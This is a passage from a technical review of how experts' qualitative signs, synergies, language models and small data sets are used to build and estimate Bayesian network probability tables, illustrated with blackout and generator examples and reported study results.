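p(both) + p(neither) − p(station) − p(line) = −(1 − n) · (1 − a) · (1 − b)

None of the three factors on the right can be negative, so the noisy-or never has a positive additive synergy. On some nights either fault alone would have been enough, and the second then adds nothing.

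The engineer gave 0.1 for neither fault, 0.5 for the station fault alone and 0.2 for the line fault alone, so a is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and b is 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. The formula then gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.889 = 0.556 for both faults, while the engineer said 0.7. A positive synergy requires a probability of at least 0.6 for both faults. The engineer's positive sign therefore rules out the noisy-or before anyone estimates a number. The product synergies would not have ruled it out, because the noisy-or satisfies both of the engineer's minus signs, one of them as an equality.

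The other common formulas can also fail on this table. The comparison below uses at most three of the engineer's judgements for each formula. "Noisy-and" here means that the two faults cause a blackout only when they occur together, though the background cause can still produce one without them.

| | p(neither) | p(station) | p(line) | p(both) | Additive synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
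| **Noisy-or** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.556 | −0.044 |
| **Linear interpolation** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Noisy-and** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |

An expert's statement about synergy can help choose a formula. Clearly negative synergy leaves the noisy-or as a candidate, and "no synergy" suggests interpolation. Positive synergy rules out both, but the noisy-and fits only if each fault is nearly harmless by itself.

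Van Gerven, Lucas and van der Weide (2008), in *A generic qualitative characterization of independence of causal influence*, work out this idea in general. In their models, each cause acts through its own hidden yes/no mechanism, and a logical rule over the mechanisms determines the effect. There are 16 such rules for two causes, including "or" and "and", 256 for three and 65,536 for four. For each rule, they derive which influences and synergies have a definite sign whatever the numbers are. They also use an expert's signs to derive the properties that a rule must have.

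Van Gerven and colleagues give the example of a patient with a serious illness and two drugs. Either drug can save the patient, but if both take effect, they interact and the patient dies. The illness has a negative influence on survival, which excludes "and" and "or", since every cause in those models has a positive influence. The sign of each drug's influence depends on the illness and the other drug, and the two drugs have a negative additive synergy. Van Gerven and colleagues expect a few signs to sharply reduce the number of candidate rules, because most rules give ambiguous signs and most real systems do not. They did not test this with experts.

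The noisy-or often fits better in practice than its strict assumption suggests. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study in which a version for variables with more than two values fitted up to half of the tables well in two of three networks. In another study they cite, applying the noisy-or with a background cause to a swine fever network cut the number of probabilities from 470 to 348. That study cautiously concluded that the simplification was acceptable for diagnosis. Synergy questions are worth the expert's time for the tables that the noisy-or does not fit well.

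### Interpolating between known rows

When variables have several ordered values, builders more often use formulas based on weights. In the *ranked nodes* method, the expert gives each parent a weight and states how variable the effect is. The formula places a bell-shaped distribution around a weighted combination of the parents' values. The expert usually finds suitable weights by trial and error. *Functional interpolation* instead starts from the effect's distribution for every combination of the parents' best and worst values, which is 2^n distributions for n parents, and fills in the rows between them. In the blackout example, each parent has only two values, so those distributions are already the whole table. The method helps only if parents have more than two values.

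Blomaard and colleagues compared both with InterBeta, which interpolates between the best and worst rows. Their largest table from experts, about sea ice and polar bears, had 72 rows of four probabilities, or 288 entries. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows when the formula gives too little probability to outcomes the expert considers likely. They also counted how often the formula and the expert agreed on the most likely value.

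| Method | Numbers needed | Average divergence | Agreement on most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, a weight for each parent | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, a weight for each parent value | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta, a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

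Using three weights nearly halves InterBeta's error, but adding seven more hardly reduces it further. More information can even make the result worse. When Blomaard and colleagues added a middle row to the best and worst rows, the divergence rose from 0.23 to 1.03. These figures are best cases because a program chose the inputs.

Blomaard and colleagues list the absence of synergy as an assumption of the version with a weight for each parent value. The two versions with fewer numbers are special cases of that one, so they share the assumption. Only the version with a weight for each row can represent faults that reinforce each other, and it needs 78 numbers. If an expert reports strong synergies, the builder therefore has reason to distrust the other versions.

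### Grouping the causes that interact

A builder can also shrink a table by changing the graph around it. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) tests five ways of doing this on one table from a published network of cardiovascular risk. The table gives the probability of anxiety for each combination of sex, depression, hypertension and sleep duration, in 24 rows. The network's probabilities came from over 200,000 health records of Spanish workers, so the researchers could treat the table as the truth. For each method, a program searched for the version with the smallest total error in the probability over the 24 rows.

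| Method | Numbers needed | Total error | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one parent | 12 | 0.65 | 0.027 |
| Merge two parents into one yes/no variable | 8 | 0.51 | 0.021 |
| Merge all parents into one yes/no variable | 2 | 1.27 | 0.053 |
| A separate mechanism for each parent | 9 | 0.55 | 0.023 |
| A shared mechanism for parents that interact | 14 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

Merging two parents gave a smaller error than separate mechanisms and needed one number fewer, although the paper's text says separate mechanisms did better. The paper suggests asking experts in ordinary language which parents are weakest or belong together, which is easier than asking for probabilities. The program's choices cast some doubt on this suggestion. The best parent to drop was depression, and the best merger combined hypertension with sleeping more than nine hours. A doctor asked which factors matter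 least for anxiety would probably not have named depression. One table can't show how often experts would choose well, but an expert's version could be much further from the truth than these scores suggest.

The method with the smallest error lets several parents act through one mechanism. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) introduced it in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* because they consider the usual assumption, a separate and independent mechanism for each cause, too strong for most real systems. The builder divides the parents into groups. Parents within a group can interact in any way, but the groups act independently. In one version, a noisy-or with six parents in three groups needs three numbers instead of six. The expert must also describe how the parents within each group combine, for instance that either heavy rain or strong wind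 is enough. The paper does not test the model on data or with experts.

We can use additive synergy to find the groups, at least when the groups combine like a noisy-or. Suppose a blown transformer is a third cause of blackouts, and the engineer sees no special interaction between it and the other two faults. The station and the line have a positive synergy, so they go into one group and keep their four numbers, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The transformer gets its own group and one number, the probability that it causes a blackout by itself. The model then needs five numbers instead of eight, and it keeps the synergy the engineer reported. If the engineer had also reported a positive synergy between the transformer and either fault, all three would have to share a group, which would need all eight numbers.

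### Language models as the expert

If no expert is available, a builder can put the questions to a language model. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested this on 80 published networks from fields including medicine, engineering and business, each with at most 50 variables. They gave each model the relevant part of the graph and a short description of the variables and their values. They asked for every conditional probability, either one value or one whole distribution at a time, and compared the resulting network with the published one. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

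Most of the models came closer to the published networks than a baseline that gives every value the same probability. That baseline is easy to beat, though, since a doctor who knows that a disease is rare would do better. For GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improvement over the baseline was significant at the 1% level when the researchers asked about each value separately. Seven of eight models did better when asked this way than when asked for the whole distribution. Two models trained to reason at length, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts.

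The researchers also tested the networks on nine classification datasets, scoring predictions with the F1 measure, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. With GPT-4o's tables and no data, a simple network in which the class is the only parent of every other variable averaged 0.61. Random guessing averaged 0.50, and tables estimated from just ten records averaged 0.69. Scores for GPT-4o's tables varied widely between datasets, with 0.77 on one set of heart disease data and 0.40 on the voting records of members of Congress. Combining its tables with the ten records raised the average to 0.72, so its probabilities were more useful as a starting point than as a replacement for data. Nafar and colleagues note that the models may have seen the published networks during training.

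*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build both the network and its numbers. Given a decision between two outcomes, the model lists many relevant factors and then selects those that apply to the case. It estimates the probability of the first outcome given each factor, and a program combines the estimates in two networks. One treats the factors as independent given the outcome, and the other adds hidden variables that link related factors. Qiu and colleagues report fewer "unknown" answers and more reliable probabilities than with direct questioning.

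The method uses the probability of the outcome given a factor in place of the probability of the factor given the outcome. This does no harm in the simpler network, where only the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities matters, because the outcomes start out equally likely and the ratio is therefore the same in either direction. In the network with hidden variables, the method uses the same number as the probability of a factor given a hidden variable, which is a different quantity, so the swap is only a rough approximation.

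Neither study asks for the signs of influences or synergies. ANCHOR comes closest, by having the language model label each factor as supporting one outcome, supporting the other, or neutral. These labels resemble plus, minus and zero signs, but they describe a factor's effect in general, while the sign of an influence must hold for every combination of the other parents' values. They also don't cover pairs of factors, as synergies do. The 80 published networks could be used to test language models directly, since a program can compute the sign of every arrow and synergy from the networks' tables and compare it with a model's answer. Such a test would also show whether language models, like the swine fever experts, are better at ordering probabilities than at estimating them.

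## Estimating the numbers from small data sets under the expert's signs

A network builder without any records has to pick numbers from the ranges the expert's answers allow, or reason with the ranges themselves. More often a few records exist, but too few to give reliable estimates. Suppose the town's backup generator failed to start in 3 of the utility's 5 tests in mild weather and in 4 of its 10 tests in frost. Using these frequencies as estimates gives a failure probability of 0.6 in mild weather and 0.4 in frost. The engineer says that frost makes a failure more likely, so these estimates are in the wrong order.

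Small samples often contradict the expert's signs. If the true probabilities of failure were 0.4 in mild weather and 0.6 in frost, and the utility ran five tests in each, the mild-weather tests would show more failures about one time in six. With fifty tests in each, this would happen less than 2% of the time. The records show roughly how large the probabilities are, which the signs can't, and the signs correct their order, so using both can give better estimates than using either alone. The signs help less as records accumulate, because a sign doesn't change the estimates once the records agree with it.

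### Pooling records that break a sign

Feelders and van der Gaag built an estimator on this idea. Feelders and van der Gaag, in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints*, take the shares observed in the records and look for the closest probabilities that respect the signs. They measure closeness by squared differences, weighted by the number of records. If m is the probability of a failure in mild weather and f the probability in frost, the program minimises

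5 · (m − 0.6)² + 10 · (f − 0.4)², subject to m ≤ f

Without the constraint the answer would be 0.6 and 0.4, which breaks it. The best permitted pair therefore lies on the boundary, where m = f, and the sum is smallest there at the weighted average:

(5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4) / 15 = 7/15 = 0.467

Both probabilities become 0.467, or 7 failures in 15 tests, as if the weather made no difference. Statisticians call this method *isotonic regression*. For a yes/no effect, it also gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the permitted probabilities that make the records most probable.

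With two signed causes, some pairs of table entries have no order between them, and the program has to decide which entries to pool. Suppose old fuel also makes a failure more likely:

| Weather and fuel | Failures / tests | Observed share | Estimate under both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, fresh | 3 / 5 | 0.60 | 0.467 |
| Frost, fresh | 4 / 10 | 0.40 | 0.467 |
| Mild, old | 6 / 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
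| Frost, old | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Feelders and van der Gaag use an algorithm based on *lower sets*. A lower set is a group of entries that includes every entry the signs place below any of its members. This table has five: the first row alone, the first two rows, the first and third, the first three, and all four. Their pooled shares are 0.60, 0.467, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.60. The first two rows have the lowest pooled share, so the algorithm assigns 0.467 to both, removes them, and repeats the procedure on the rest. The other two rows are already in order, so they keep their observed shares.

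The number of lower sets grows from 5 for two signed parents to 167 for four, 7,580 for five and nearly eight million for six. Feelders and van der Gaag therefore regard five or six signed parents as the limit. Parents without a sign add less computation, because they split the table into separate parts that the program can solve one at a time.

*A new Parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (Feelders, 2007) removes most of this limit by correcting the table one parent at a time and cycling through the parents until the numbers settle. It also handles effects with several ordered values, by applying the regression separately to the probability of "this value or lower" for each value. The result always satisfies stochastic dominance, but it is no longer exactly the maximum-likelihood estimate. The maximum-likelihood algorithm that Feelders used for comparison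 has to list every corner of the feasible set. For a three-valued effect, there are 10 corners with one three-valued parent, 175 with two and 211,250 with three.

Sometimes the records don't cover a combination of causes. If the utility had never tested old fuel in mild weather, any probability from 0.467 to 0.80 would fit the records and the signs equally well. Feelders and van der Gaag start such a probability at 0.5 and give it no weight, so it changes only if 0.5 violates a sign.

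The method can also use numbers from the interview by treating each as a chosen number of imaginary records. Suppose the engineer puts the probability of a failure with fresh fuel at 0.2 in mild weather and 0.5 in frost, and the builder counts each figure as ten tests. Adding these to the real records gives failure shares of (3 + 2)/15 = 0.33 in mild weather and (4 + 5)/20 = 0.45 in frost. The share is higher in frost, as the sign requires, so no pooling is necessary.

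### When pooling erases the influence

The engineer said that frost matters, but in the pooled estimates it has no effect. The same thing happens in an example from Feelders and van der Gaag's paper. Of 50 imaginary patients, 14 have raised blood calcium and no brain tumour, and 13 of those 14 fall into a coma. Two have both conditions, and one of them falls into a coma. The raw estimates of 0.93 and 0.50 imply that a brain tumour protects against coma. Pooling gives 14/16 = 0.875 for both groups, so the tumour has no effect in patients with raised calcium. A doctor would still object to this, though less than to the raw estimates.

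One remedy is to require a minimum difference between the estimates. If an expert says that a tumour raises the probability of a coma by at least 0.1, the estimates become 0.914 and 0.814. The same margin would put the generator's failure probabilities at about 0.40 in mild weather and 0.50 in frost. But setting a margin requires the expert to give a number, and experts gave signs because they found numbers hard to provide. Feelders and van der Gaag suggest asking for a margin only where pooling has produced an equality that the expert rejects. They doubt that experts would accept the results of a standard margin on every arrow.

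Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, used a standard margin. Margins add up along a chain of comparisons, so even a small margin can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. With two three-valued parents, the longest chain has four steps, so a margin applied to every step cannot exceed 0.25. They therefore divided one overall margin by the length of the longest chain in each table. Their program had trouble finding a table that satisfied the constraints when the overall margin exceeded 0.2.

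In *Parameter Learning for Bayesian Networks with Strict Qualitative Influences*, Feelders and van Straalen (2007) fit a logistic regression, a smooth formula in which every cause has some effect, and average its probabilities with the pooled ones, so the expert doesn't have to supply a number. In their experiments, this removed a large part of the unwanted equalities and did no worse than pooling alone.

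### Penalties instead of pooling

Isotonic regression handles statements about which of two probabilities is larger. An additive synergy compares sums of probabilities, so it needs a more general method. Altendorf and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, the usual measure of how well probabilities fit the records. For the generator, the penalty is a weight w times (m − f)² when m exceeds f and zero otherwise. The best estimates of m and f are 0.52 and 0.44 with a weight of 10, and 0.475 and 0.463 with a weight of 100. As the weight grows, both approach the pooled value of 0.467. The program raises the weight until the violations disappear.

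An effect with several values gets one penalty for each inequality in the definition of stochastic dominance. Computation grows only linearly with the number of inequalities, but the search is less reliable than pooling. Altendorf and colleagues report that their optimiser sometimes stalled near the boundary, and that they had to change the weight slightly and restart the optimiser, perhaps many times.

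*Knowledge Intensive Learning* (Yang and Natarajan, 2013) extended the penalties to additive synergy. For a positive synergy, the violation is the amount by which the sum for the two single causes exceeds the sum for "both" and "neither". In the generator's table after pooling, the single causes add up to 1.067 and "both" and "neither" to 1.267, so a positive synergy would incur no penalty and a negative one would be violated by 0.2.

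### Records with gaps

Some variables never appear in the records. Wittig and Jameson (2000), in *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks*, studied a help system that gives spoken instructions. Its records show how long users took and how many errors they made, but not their mental load. The standard way to estimate probability tables from such incomplete records is the *EM algorithm*. It uses the current tables to calculate the probability of each possible missing value, re-estimates the tables using those probabilities as fractional counts, and repeats.

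EM can settle on tables that fit the data but make no sense, such as ones in which a heavier load reduces errors. Wittig and Jameson therefore alternate each EM step with a step that reduces a penalty for violating the signs. They justify the penalty by treating the expert's agreement to the signs as one additional observation, which becomes less probable the more the tables violate the signs. Unlike ordinary EM, the combined procedure is not guaranteed to improve at every step.

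They tested it on data generated from two networks they had specified themselves, with 1,000 records for the help system and 200 for an abstract network. For each network, they started from ten random sets of tables and measured how much worse the learned network fit new cases than the original did. The signs reduced this gap by 9% on average for the help system and by 57% for the abstract network, which had fewer records.

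Much of the gain came from preventing overfitting, in which the tables reflect accidents of the sample. In the second network, ordinary EM could have achieved the best fit of all if it had stopped between the fifth and tenth rounds. A user with few records can't easily know when to stop, and the signs made the stopping time matter much less.

*Learning from incomplete data in Bayesian networks with qualitative influences* (2016) combines EM with isotonic regression. One version applies the regression after every round of EM, and another, which needs less computation, applies it once, after EM finishes. Both improved on ordinary EM, more so when a larger proportion of the data was missing, and the two did equally well.

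### How many arrows have a sign

An expert's signs can help only where the real influence has a sign. Zhou, Fenton and Zhu (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Bayesian Network Parameter Learning with Monotonic Influence Constraints*, checked every arrow in 12 published networks, most built at least partly by experts. Of the 780 arrows, 491 (63%) had a positive or negative sign that held for every combination of the other parents' values.

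One network distorts this total. Andes has 338 arrows, and all but one are monotonic. The five smallest networks, with four to eight arrows each, are also mostly monotonic. In the remaining six, the share ranges from 12% to 43%, and 131 of 416 arrows (31%) have a sign:

| Network | Arrows | Arrows with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 46 | 20 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 23 |
| Hepar2 | 123 | 46 |
| Insurance | 52 | 11 |
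| Sachs | 17 | 2 |
| Win95pts | 112 | 29 |

In a typical network of moderate size, an interviewer should expect a valid sign on perhaps a third of the arrows. A better ordering of each variable's values could give more arrows a sign. Context-specific signs, which Zhou and colleagues did not count, would add more signs.

### What signs add to the records

Zhou and colleagues then treated the published tables as the truth, generated 50, 100 or 500 records from each network, and tried to recover the tables in four ways. They used the records alone, the records with the signs, the records with a flat prior, and the records with both. The flat prior, which needs no expert, adds one imaginary record for every value of a variable in each row of its table. The figures are Kullback–Leibler divergences averaged over the 12 networks, and a lower figure means a closer match.

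| Estimated from | 50 records | 100 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records alone | 1.98 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Records and signs | 1.43 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Records and flat prior | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Records, flat prior and signs | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement comes from the flat prior, partly because the error measure heavily penalises a probability of zero for something that can happen, and small samples produce many zeros. The fair way to test the signs is therefore to compare the last two rows, which differ by 14% at 50 and 100 records and by 19% at 500. The paper reports 16.3% for 50 records because it divides the gain by the smaller of the two errors. The absolute gain shrinks from 0.07 to 0.05 as the number of records grows.

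The gain was smaller in experiments with a network for oesophageal cancer. Feelders and van der Gaag reduced the network to 40 yes/no variables, derived the signs from its own probabilities, and generated samples from it. In *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters with Prior Knowledge about Context-Specific Qualitative Influences*, they report that the signs lowered the error from 0.525 to 0.504 with 50 patients and from 0.0225 to 0.0219 with 1,500. Adding two or three patients to the 50 would have lowered the error by roughly as much as the signs did.

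They found larger gains in the six-variable brain tumour network. With 20 records, the plus signs reduced the error from 0.215 to 0.189. Adding a zero sign, for situations in which a cause makes no difference, reduced it to 0.181. The zero remained useful longer than the plus signs. At 1,500 records, the plus signs alone lowered the error by 5%, and adding the zero brought the reduction to 16%. This makes sense, because a zero replaces two unknown probabilities with one however many records there are, while a plus has no effect once the records agree with it.

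The flat prior pulls every probability towards the middle, which makes all influences look weaker, but the expert's signs can correct this. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Bayesian Networks using the Constrained Maximum a Posteriori Probability Method*, replace the flat prior with imaginary records that match the average of all the tables the constraints permit. For two causes with plus signs, the effect's average probability is 0.2 when neither cause is present, 0.5 when one is and 0.8 when both are, instead of 0.5 in every case. They report that their method outperformed most existing ones on 13 standard networks, especially with very few records. However, these averages are too high for a rare effect such as a blackout.

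Gains on real data have been less certain. Feelders used records of 546 houses near Windsor, Canada, to estimate the probability of each of four price bands from a house's lot size and number of bedrooms, with a plus sign for both. The average prediction error on the remaining houses fell from 1.273 to 1.249 with 20 houses, and from 1.196 to 1.192 with 100. Neither improvement was statistically significant, even though the tables estimated from 97 of the 100 samples of 20 houses violated a sign and had to be corrected.

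Altendorf and colleagues report better accuracy on five real data sets, particularly with fewer than ten training examples. They had chosen ten data sets but dropped five in which some variables had 8 to 11 parents, because the optimisation became too difficult with tables that large, which are the ones an expert most needs help with.

### When the signs are wrong

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately reversed some signs and repeated the estimates with 100 records. With one wrong sign in each network, the average error rose from 0.36 to 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.42 for the flat prior without signs. In eight of the twelve networks, the remaining correct signs still made the estimates better than the flat prior alone, and the four exceptions were all small networks. In the earthquake network, where one of the four signs was wrong, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.46. (The paper lists three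 exceptions, but its figures for a fourth network, Asia, are 0.41 with the wrong sign and 0.34 without signs.) In the Alarm network, the signs still helped when up to 5 of the 20 were wrong.

They considered an error rate above 5% unrealistic for experts. The swine fever meetings suggest that this may be optimistic for all but the simplest signs, although the experts there were giving numbers.

Feelders tried a more extreme test, in which both signs on a table were the opposite of the truth. With few records, the estimates were still better than those without signs, because wrong signs conflict with the records almost everywhere. The program therefore pools nearly everything, which reduces the noise in small samples, as any smoothing would. After Feelders added a flat prior to both methods, the wrong signs gave a small benefit with 5 or 10 records per combination of causes, but by 20 they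 made the maximum-likelihood estimates worse than those without signs. When the true influences were stronger, wrong signs made the estimates worse even in the smallest samples.

This result should make us cautious about any experiment that compares signs with unsmoothed records, since part of the gain would have appeared with any signs. It also means better predictions don't show that an expert's signs are right.

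### Do synergies help as well?

Yang and Natarajan tested synergies on 11 public data sets, including heart disease, diabetes and credit approval. Each data set provided 100 to 300 records of one yes/no effect and its four to seven causes. They supplied the signs and synergies themselves. For breast cancer recurrence, for example, they gave age and menopause a positive synergy, and tumour size and degree of malignancy a negative one.

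They also combined these statements with the noisy-or by grouping together causes that interact, much as Drury and colleagues later did. A program learns each group's small table and the group's strength together. Yang and Natarajan prove that a synergy within a group also holds in the full table, so the expert's statement remains true of the finished network.

They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Adding the signs to the records raised the AUC in all 11 data sets, and signs or synergies did significantly better than the noisy-or alone in nine. Adding the noisy-or to the signs or synergies raised the AUC in seven, made no significant difference in three, and lowered it very slightly in one.

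Synergies added little. They performed about as well as plain signs in most data sets and significantly worse for breast cancer. Combined with the noisy-or, they beat signs in three of the 11. The results support the noisy-or and the signs much better than they support the synergies, although the paper's abstract says the experiments conclusively prove the advantage of the noisy-or with synergies.

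Measuring with AUC may have hidden some of the benefit of synergies, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities and a synergy mostly changes how far apart they are. Testing the probabilities themselves, such as a dispatcher's estimate of the risk of a blackout, might show more benefit. Synergies also remove much less of the feasible set than influences do, as in the blackout table.

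### Narrowing ranges instead of single numbers

With few records, a builder may prefer to keep a range for each probability, as credal networks do, and leave some cases undecided. Mathur, Antonucci and Natarajan (2024), in *Learning Credal Conditional Probability Tables with Qualitative Knowledge*, start from the records alone. They add one imaginary record whose outcome is unknown, so 3 failures in 5 tests put the probability of failure between 3/6 and 4/6, or 0.50 and 0.67. The range is 0.73 to 0.82 for 8 failures in 10 tests, and 0 to 1 when there are no tests.

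The signs then rule out values that appear in no permitted table. Suppose the generator failed in 3 of 5 tests with neither frost nor old fuel and in 8 of 10 with both, and nobody has tested old fuel without frost. Plus signs for frost and old fuel narrow the missing failure probability from the full range to between 0.50 and 0.82. The signs help most here because there are no records for this case.

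The records and signs can also conflict. The original generator data give a range of 0.50 to 0.67 in mild weather and 0.36 to 0.45 in frost, so no pair of values from these ranges satisfies the plus sign. When this happens, Mathur and colleagues use penalties to look for a compromise. An earlier method by de Campos and Cozman applied the signs to the imaginary records instead, which doesn't guarantee that the final ranges satisfy the signs.

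The tests used five medical data sets of 185 to 392 patients, with the signs taken from earlier work. The program gives an answer only if one outcome's lowest probability is higher than the other's highest.

| Data set | Accuracy, single numbers | Undecided, ranges | Accuracy, ranges | Undecided, ranges and signs | Accuracy, ranges and signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer survival | 0.73 | 9% | 0.77 | 5% | 0.76 |
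| Diabetes | 0.68 | 35% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.72 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 0.69 | 31% | 0.80 | 8% | 0.76 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.94 | 1% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.95 |
| Heart disease | 0.57 | 39% | 0.67 | 8% | 0.63 |

Mathur and colleagues report that signs reduced the undecided cases by 64.4% on average, for a relative loss in accuracy of 3.4%. The second figure understates how inaccurate the new answers were, because it averages them with the easier ones that the program was already giving. If the signs left those earlier answers unchanged, the newly decided cases had an accuracy of about 64% for diabetes and for breast cancer recurrence, and 55% for heart disease, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. "Undecided" may have been the better answer for a doctor who could order another test.

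### Signs from practising experts

Almost none of these experiments used signs from an expert. Zhou and colleagues took the signs for their 12 networks from the true tables, as Feelders and van der Gaag did for the oesophageal cancer network. Wittig and Jameson wrote both the networks and the signs. For the real data sets, the researchers took the signs from common knowledge and published studies. Altendorf and colleagues deliberately chose theirs before looking at the data, which is closer to what an expert does.

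Common knowledge can be wrong about a particular population. In one test on records of Pima women, Feelders used three signs from Altendorf and colleagues, under which body-mass index tends to rise with age, number of pregnancies and family risk of diabetes. The sign for pregnancies did not hold in the complete data set. The estimates with all three signs still predicted slightly better than those without, scoring 1.112 against 1.154 with 20 records (lower is better). The difference wasn't significant, and smoothing may account for some of it.

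The exception is a network for trauma care, which Zhou and colleagues tested with signs from medical experts. Trauma specialists had built its graph, which has 18 discrete and 11 continuous variables. The experts gave four signs, stating that greater age, severe head injury, a blood-clotting disorder and dangerously poor blood flow each increase the patient's risk of death within 48 hours. Zhou and colleagues used the records of 105 patients from a German hospital, half to estimate the tables and half to test them.

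| Estimated from | AUC for predicting death |
|---|---|
| Records alone | 0.829 |
| Records and signs | 0.859 |
| Records and flat prior | 0.872 |
| Records, flat prior and signs | 0.938 |

The full method did significantly better than using the records alone or the records with signs. Its advantage over the flat prior, the comparison that isolates the experts' contribution, was not statistically significant. With only about 50 patients in the test half, a real improvement of that size would be hard to confirm.
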